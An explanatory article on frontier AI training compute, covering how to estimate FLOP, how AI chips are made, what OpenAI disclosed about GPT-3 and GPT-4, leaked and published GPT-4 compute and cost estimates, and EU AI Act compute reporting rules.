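# Compute and Chip Supply as Limits on Frontier AI

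## What is training compute, and what goes into an AI chip?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. More of it has generally given better models, and the developers of frontier models (the most capable in the world at their release) use enormous amounts. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the specialised chips they need, and the United States restricts the sale of these chips to China. How much larger developers can make their models depends partly on how many chips exist, how fast the chips are and who may buy them.

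The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. People write these large quantities in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

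### Two ways to calculate training compute

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model reads text in fragments called tokens, predicts each next token, and has its parameters nudged towards a better prediction. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

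training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A single H100 running at full speed would take about 1,200 years to do that much computation.

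The factor of six is an approximation that leaves out attention, the computation that compares tokens with one another. Attention compute grows faster than the length of the text. Nvidia, in its benchmarking instructions for the same model, counts 2.17e16 FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives.

A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the calculation should use only the parameters active per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give an estimate about thirty times too high.

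The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Meta reached 38–43% on Llama 3.1 405B, using up to about 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the run lasted 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Multiplying 16,000 chips by 1e15 FLOP per second per chip, 40% utilisation and 6.2 million seconds gives about 4e25 FLOP.

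Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces, provides a check on the duration. It lists 30.84 million hours of chip time for the 405B model, which would take 16,000 chips 80 days. Stoppages may explain the extra eight days. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them from hardware faults, and reported that a little over 90% of elapsed time went to useful training.

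The two methods agree to within about 5%, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the utilisation figure of 0.4 already depends on the parameter and token counts. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the model's arithmetic by what the chips could have done at peak speed. The agreement does confirm that the published chip count and the estimated duration fit the published size of the model.

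Most developers don't publish utilisation figures, so outsiders have to assume one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and spends much of the time generating its own attempts. The 15–35% range alone makes the resulting compute estimate uncertain by a factor of more than two.

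Regulators use the same two methods. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in its guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares the two and calls for standardised methods, since the compute used by complex architectures is hard to count.

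### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit, so the calculation above uses the 16-bit peak, rounded to 1e15 FLOP/s. Using the 8-bit peak would have doubled the answer. A training run in 8-bit performs as many operations as the same run in 16-bit, but can finish in about half the time.

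The number formats commonly used for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Training in 4-bit is the newest step. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit. Its prediction error stayed close to that of a matching model trained in 8-bit, though a small gap opened late in the run. By the first formula, the run took about 7e23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares 4-bit recipes on models of up to 30 billion parameters and notes that many promising techniques remain untested beyond small models and short runs. Earlier formats took three to four years to spread widely, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread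 adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025).

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs of various types in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

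The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which makes it the better chip for many purposes, but it counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster. This omission matters most for running trained models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

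### What else developers use compute for

Training compute normally means the computation used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers experiment at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Afterward, they need chips to run the model for users, which is called inference.

The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors before the year ended. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the research and development figure, according to Denain and Wu. They found 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed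 their compute spending when they went public. Final runs probably make up a somewhat higher share of the actual FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between inference and research and development.

Two models can rank differently on training compute than on total development compute. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more compute for GPT-5's development as a whole.

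### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the numbers it is working on and deliver them quickly enough to keep it busy. The table shows the stages a chip goes through from design to use. The timings for dies, memory and packaging are Epoch AI's working assumptions, counted back from the day the finished chip ships, with ranges in brackets.

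| Step | Main companies | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Takes a year or longer, before manufacture |
| Lithography machines | ASML | In place at the factory before manufacture |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Wafer finished about 10 weeks before shipment (8–14) |
| Testing and cutting the wafer | TSMC and partners | 1–4 weeks of work before packaging |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Ready about 8 weeks before shipment (8–16) |
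| Packaging | TSMC | Starts about 8 weeks before shipment (6–10) |
| Server assembly | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others | Usually after the chip ships |
| Installation in a data centre | Cloud and AI companies | After the server arrives |

On these figures, a chip that ships in mid-December contains a die that TSMC finished in early October. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the fabrication of logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment. The figures may differ partly because the 10-week figure counts from when a wafer is finished, and work on it starts well before then.

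Chip design ends with a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. Nvidia and AMD each have tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Google and Amazon rely more on partners. Google decides the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI, 2025). Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chips with help from two outside firms.

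TSMC makes the dies on wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Today's leading AI chips are made on process nodes, or manufacturing generations, with names from "3 nm" to "5 nm". The numbers no longer match any measured length on the chip. Each wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies.

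The memory comes from a separate industry. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips to make HBM and send the stacks to TSMC. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and newer designs have more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than three times as much as the H100.

Packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A packaging mistake is expensive because it can ruin the dies and memory already on the package. Packaging cannot begin until both have arrived, so a shortage of either delays the chip.

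A finished chip still has to go into a server. The servers Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B each held eight H100s and two ordinary processors. Most of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips go into racks of 72 that work almost as one large machine. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of these systems, and some large cloud companies build their own.

The data centre then supplies networking, cooling and electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI estimates that it draws about 1,700 watts with its share of the supporting equipment, which implies that Meta's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. Installation takes further time, so chip sales figures include chips that developers cannot use yet.

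## What does the GPT-4 technical report say about training compute?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's training compute, the number or type of chips, the length of the training run or the cost. Its graphs comparing GPT-4 with smaller models are good evidence that developers can predict some results of a large run from much smaller ones. However, the graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't use them to work out how large the run was.

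The GPT-4 technical report doesn't disclose how much compute OpenAI used to train the model, which it released in March 2023. Most of the report covers exam scores, limitations and safety tests. An early section states that it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", the dataset or the training method. OpenAI cites competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons, without explaining either. A competitor would presumably find GPT-4 easier to match if it knew how much compute to buy. The safety worry may be that the same information would help careless developers. OpenAI planned to share more technical detail with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

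### What OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-3

Three years earlier, OpenAI had published its full calculation of GPT-3's training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) multiplies 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens and by six operations per parameter per token to get 3.14e23 FLOP. It gives the same details for seven smaller versions, the smallest of which used about 1/1,400 as much compute.

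| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 174.6 billion | Not given |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Not given |
| Training compute | 3.14e23 FLOP | Appears only as "1" on graphs |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide | Transformer, the standard design for language models |
| Training data | Five sources and the weight of each | Public and licensed data |
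| Chips | Nvidia V100, number not given | Not given |
| Data centre | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Later papers gave more detail about GPT-3's training. OpenAI measured the model's total training FLOP and the speed and power draw of the chips used to train it for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which puts the electricity used at 1,287 megawatt-hours. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) adds that the run used 10,000 V100s and took 405 V100-years. If every chip ran throughout, training would have lasted about 15 days, with each chip averaging about 25 trillion FLOP/s.

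Before GPT-4, developers commonly published training compute figures. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google reported that it trained its largest dialogue model on 1,024 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilisation, for a total of 3.55e23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute for five model families from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, up to 2.5e24 FLOP for Google's PaLM.

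But even published figures can conflict. *Emergent Abilities* lists the same LaMDA model at 5.54e23 FLOP, over 50% more than Google's total. The higher figure is calculated from parameters and training tokens, and the lower one from the number of chips and training time. It isn't clear which is right, but the discrepancy was found only because both sets of inputs were public.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

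Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI wanted to know GPT-4's final loss in advance because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. It therefore developed training methods that behave the same way at small and large scales, and checked them by predicting that loss.

For the test, OpenAI used code from its own internal codebase, which was not in the training data. It trained a series of smaller models, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

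L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model could predict with certainty what name a programmer will choose for a variable.

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the predicted curve. The report shows this on a graph but gives no numerical error and no values for the constants a, b and c. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, because the code used to measure the loss is private.

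Setting GPT-4's compute to 1 hides the absolute amount. If GPT-4 used K FLOP, redrawing the graph in FLOP would change a to aK^(−b) and leave the exponent b and the floor c the same. A curve of the same shape fits equally well whether GPT-4 used 1e24 or 1e26 FLOP, so readers cannot use the graph to tell which figure is right.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the method works, with a = 0.2, b = −0.15 and c = 1. The middle column of the table gives the loss from the formula. The last column gives the loss predicted by a simple power law, with no constant c, fitted to only the two smallest runs.

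| Compute, as a fraction of the full run | Loss, with a floor of 1 | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| One hundredth | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Full run | 1.20 | 0.86 |

The simple power law matches both small runs exactly but predicts a loss of 0.86 for the full run, which is impossible because no amount of compute could push the loss below 1. Only the part of the loss above 1 shrinks by the same percentage with each hundredfold increase in compute, but the simple law applies this pattern to the whole loss. The loss falls by about 30% between one millionth and one ten-thousandth of full compute, so the simple law predicts another 30% fall for every further hundredfold increase.

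The formula has three unknowns, so a developer needs at least three runs to estimate the floor, and more in practice because each measured loss contains some noise. The runs also have to span a wide range of compute, because over a narrow range the curve looks much the same with and without a floor.

A developer can plan a large run this way using little extra compute. A hundred small runs, each using one ten-thousandth of the final run's compute, would together use 1% of it. The developer can use their results to choose settings and to check the large run while it is under way, since a loss well above the expected value suggests a fault. The results also show how far the loss would fall with more compute. In the invented example, ten times the full run's compute would lower the loss from 1.20 to about 1.14.

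The formula takes compute as an input, so a developer cannot use it to work out whether the chips for that larger run exist or what they would cost. It also does not predict what a model with a loss of 1.14 could do that one with a loss of 1.20 could not.

### How well OpenAI predicted abilities

OpenAI tried to go beyond loss with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce working code. OpenAI used this relationship:

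−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. On the left-hand side, a pass rate of 10% on a problem counts as 2.3, 50% as 0.69, and 100% as zero, so the average falls as models improve. OpenAI fitted the constants to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, ten times the limit it had used when predicting loss, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

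OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The report's graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes, without giving figures, that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The 15 missing problems limit the result more than the error on the easy ones. A small model might solve a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, and measuring such a low rate takes a very large number of attempts. If the model never succeeds, the logarithm of its success rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once. The method can predict how quickly an ability will improve only if the small models can already do the task occasionally.

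Performance trends can also reverse as models get larger. The report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether taking a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of whether the person won. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop. OpenAI acknowledges that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

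### What the credits show about the engineering

The list of contributors at the end of the report has more detail about the hardware work than the main text does. Its section on pretraining, the main stage of training, names leads for supercomputing, throughput, networking, and "uptime and stability". Ten people worked on scaling up the computer cluster. Seven worked on "hardware correctness", which probably means finding chips that return wrong answers without crashing. Another 22 are listed under "training run babysitting". OpenAI also thanks Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, for helping to design and manage the infrastructure.

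These jobs suggest that keeping a large cluster running was a substantial part of the work on GPT-4, which is consistent with Meta's later report that hardware failed several times a day during the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The jobs can't be used to estimate GPT-4's compute, because a cluster of 5,000 chips and one of 25,000 would need people in the same roles. Outsiders have instead used leaks and comparisons with other models to estimate it at roughly 2e25 FLOP.

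### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers have mostly followed OpenAI's example. Meta was an exception in 2024, when it published full details for Llama 3.1. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose about their main model. Nine of these concern compute, including the FLOP in the final run, the hardware and the energy used. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for none of the nine, Google and xAI for one each, Meta for two and DeepSeek for four.

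Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs, and both also met the other eight criteria. Their models are small by frontier standards. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

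The average score across all 100 items fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects changes in the index, which added items and made others stricter. It also covered a different set of companies, and only seven submitted their own reports, down from 14. But there are clearer cases of companies withdrawing information. AI21 Labs reported 6e23 FLOP for its 2024 model and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI credited Microsoft in the GPT-4 report, but the index found that it did not adequately disclose a compute provider for its later model o3.

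Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep compute secret because they see it as a competitive advantage, which was one of OpenAI's reasons in 2023. IBM's perfect score on compute shows that a company can publish this information, but IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to train the largest model.

Disclosure had not improved by 2026. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders need these numbers to calculate compute. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of training compute kept rising, according to a United Nations University summary of the index. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, at about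 5e26 FLOP, though companies may have kept larger runs secret.

### The legal duty to report compute

The European Union now requires developers to record their training compute, though not to publish it. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include the number of parameters, the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. These items cover most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4.

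Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The public gets a summary of the training data but no compute figure. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide.

The rules also use training compute to determine which models they cover. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm BCLP, describes the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 1e23 FLOP and can generate language or certain other kinds of output. GPT-3 would meet that compute threshold. According to the European Commission, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic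 risk, and its developer must also evaluate its risks and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 1e25 FLOP.

According to RiskTemplate, developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing 1e25 FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that they will. Regulators can therefore learn of a very large run before the model is released, but they still have to decide whether to believe the number. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, discusses how hard it is to verify declared runs and to detect undeclared ones.

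## How much compute and money did GPT-4 take?

Training GPT-4 probably took about 2.1e25 FLOP, roughly 67 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI has never confirmed a figure, and the estimate rests mainly on a single leak. Published cost estimates range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they cover different things. The lowest covers hardware depreciation and electricity for the final training run, and the highest is the purchase price of the whole cluster.

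### The leaked figures

The leak came through SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered information from "many sources", all unnamed. The details were for paying subscribers, but copies were online within a day. According to one copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation.

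An A100 can perform at most 3.12e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A run of 95 days lasts 8.2 million seconds, so at 33% utilisation:

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 8.2e6 × 0.33 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, GPT-4's training compute would be 3.2e25 FLOP. That seems too high, since Meta reached only 38–43% two years later with newer chips. According to the leak, GPT-4's utilisation was lower because hardware failed so often that OpenAI repeatedly had to restart from a saved copy of the model. Utilisation can also be far lower than 33%. The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that xAI was getting about 11% from its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. At 11%, the GPT-4 cluster would have performed 7e24 FLOP in 95 days.

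The leak also gives the model's size, which allows a second calculation. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 "experts" of 111 billion each. GPT-4 would then be a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through two experts. Each token would use about 280 billion parameters, including those that all tokens share. Copies of the leak put the training data at 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 2.2e25 FLOP (6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion).

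The two results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both sets of inputs came from the same unnamed sources, and the utilisation figure may already depend on the parameter and token counts, as with Llama 3.1 405B. The agreement shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, but careful guesses by someone who knew the field would be consistent too.

### Other evidence on the compute

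Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, a figure it calculated from hardware and training time and labels "low-precision". Its researchers used a wider range, 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, when they simulated training GPT-4 on a graphics card from 2012. According to The Decoder, they found that this would have been possible at about ten times the cost.

One cross-check comes from Inflection, a competing start-up, which reported that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Inflection had used 1e25 FLOP for the previous version, Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP. However, Inflection had no obvious way of knowing GPT-4's compute either, and may have relied on the same leak.

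Outsiders can also estimate compute from test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. The method gave 1.6e25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI says used a similar amount of training compute to GPT-4.

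But estimates from the test-score method can differ greatly from those based on hardware evidence. The method gave 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's much larger model of early 2025. Epoch AI separately estimated, partly from satellite images, that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges would give 1.1e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation.

The hardware leak is therefore the best evidence of GPT-4's training compute, despite its unnamed sources. Its details are consistent with each other, and nothing published since contradicts the total of 2.1e25 FLOP. The true total could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower, but it could be off by a factor of five only if several of the leaked numbers were wrong in the same direction. The number of chips is less certain, because a smaller cluster could have done the same work in more time. Some forum posters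 have suggested 10,000 A100s, which would have needed about six and a half months at 40% utilisation.

### From chip-hours to dollars

A 95-day run on 25,000 chips takes 57 million chip-hours. That comes to $57 million at $1 per chip-hour, or $114 million at $2.

The leaked cost was $63 million, or about $1.10 per chip-hour, according to a summary on the investing platform LongPort (2023). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) estimates $78 million, or about $1.40 per chip-hour, based on what cloud companies charge to rent chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest figure, $40 million. This is an amortised cost, which includes only a share of the hardware's purchase price. Cottier and Rahman also led the work on the $78 million estimate.

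The only figure from OpenAI comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman. When asked at an MIT event in 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman was in a position to know the real number, but it is unclear which expenses he was counting.

A much higher estimate of about half a billion dollars appeared on an online forum in 2023. It was meant to cover everything OpenAI had to spend to create GPT-4, including buying the cluster, paying staff and running the hardware during development. Leaked projections of OpenAI's 2022 expenses supported the estimate, with $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff.

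| Cost | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity |
| $63 million | Patel and Wong, as summarised by LongPort | Chip time for the final run, at about $1.10 an hour |
| $78 million | Stanford HAI | Renting the chips for the final run at cloud prices |
| $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | Value the hardware lost during the final run and all the experiments |
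| Over $100 million | Sam Altman | Not specified |
| About $500 million | Forum estimate | Buying the cluster, plus staff and running costs during development |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Buying the chips, servers and networking |

### How the $40 million estimate works

Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses value because newer chips offer more computation per dollar. At the rate they use, hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year. They count the value that chips lose during a training run as part of the run's cost.

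The paper's inputs and the leaked chip count roughly reproduce the $40 million:

1. An A100 cost about $15,000. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives $30,600 per chip, or about $770 million for 25,000.
2. A100s became available to buyers around August 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 95-day run began in about May of that year. By then each chip and its share of the equipment had fallen to 57% of the original price, or $17,400.
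3. Over the 95 days they lost a further 8% or so, about $1,460 per chip and $37 million in total.
4. Electricity, which averages 9% of the total across the models in the paper, brings the cost to about $40 million.

Only 5% of the cluster's purchase price is thus charged to the run. Faster depreciation makes the chips worth less at the start of the run but also makes them lose value more quickly during it, and these effects partly offset each other. When Cottier and colleagues roughly doubled the depreciation rate, their cost estimates rose by 30% on average.

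The true cost is higher than the estimate because the method leaves out the data centre building, its staff and the purchase of training data. The method also excludes the hours when chips sit idle between runs, which a company that owns its chips still pays for.

The authors checked their estimates against two models whose developers had published both costs and chip use. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model similar to GPT-3, implies that the model's final training run cost $1.98 million. The cloud-price method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers, the final run's share of the project's grant was about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate of $0.8–0.9 million was closer to this than the cloud-price estimate of $2 million.

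Cottier and colleagues think an amortised estimate for a model trained on Nvidia chips is accurate to within a factor of three or four. For GPT-4, that gives a range of about $12 million to $160 million, which includes every estimate in the table for the cost of the final run.

### Why the cost figures can all be roughly right

Cloud prices include the provider's profit and the cost of idle chips. A developer that owns its hardware, or has a private deal as OpenAI did with Microsoft, should pay less. Across the models in the study, cloud-price estimates were about twice the amortised ones, similar to the gap for GPT-4 ($78 million against $40 million).

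The gap can be far larger when a company makes its own chips. Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5e25 FLOP, cost $191 million at cloud prices according to Stanford HAI but $30 million by the amortised method. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that each one cost about $5,000, between a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that an equally fast Nvidia chip would have cost.

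Altman's "more than $100 million" fits the cost of the final run alone, if OpenAI paid more than $1.75 per chip-hour, and also fits the cost of the model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues estimate $90 million for hardware, assuming that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring total compute to 2.2 times that of the final run (range 1.2 to 4). In the four models they studied in this detail, hardware made up 47–64% of development costs, and most of the rest was pay for researchers and engineers. Those shares imply a total of $140–190 million for GPT-4.

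The $500 million and $800 million figures both include buying the cluster. They differ mainly because the forum estimate adds about 40% to the price of the chips for servers and networking, while Cottier and colleagues double it. Both figures are useful for judging how much money a company needs before it can train such a model, but they overstate the cost of GPT-4 itself because OpenAI could use the same chips afterwards to run GPT-4 for customers or train other models. Someone replying to the forum estimate pointed out that if the chips worked for 18 months and GPT-4's development took nine months, only half of the chips' price should count toward the model's cost.

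The amortised figure is the most useful for comparing GPT-4 with other models, because Cottier and colleagues calculated it the same way for dozens of them. The $140–190 million range is probably closer to what OpenAI spent to create GPT-4.

### How fast training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and the end of 2023, doubling about every nine months. They studied models that were among the ten with the most training compute at release. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, covered 45 such models and the current one covers 41, but both give the same growth rate. The current version's 90% confidence interval is 2.0 to 2.9. Without models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are less certain, growth was about threefold a year.

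The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because a method that underestimates every model's cost by half would still give the same rate. The cloud-price method also gave almost the same rate, 2.5-fold.

If training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold a year. But Dror Poleg found that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is about a doubling each year, and implies a record of around $400 million.

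If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the record would have passed $2 billion. The 3.5-fold rate may cover a longer period, in which costs rose faster before GPT-4 than after it. The database also has cost estimates for only some models, so it could be missing more expensive runs. Based on the runs whose costs outsiders have been able to estimate, the $1 billion forecast looks likely to come true later than the start of 2027.

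### GPT-4 as a unit of measurement

Large training runs are often compared with GPT-4's. Its estimated training compute is about twice the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI found few models that had reached that threshold in March 2024. By mid-2025 it had identified 33, and the number is certainly higher now. Fourteen of the 33 had compute estimates above GPT-4's.

These counts are approximate. Only nine of the 33 models had "high-precision" estimates, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 belonged in the count. It gave no figure for eight of the 33, which it included because of their performance and their developers' computing resources.

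Computing capacity has grown considerably since OpenAI trained GPT-4. In December 2025, Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. The site could complete about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for one. Lee used 16-bit speeds because OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4 that way.

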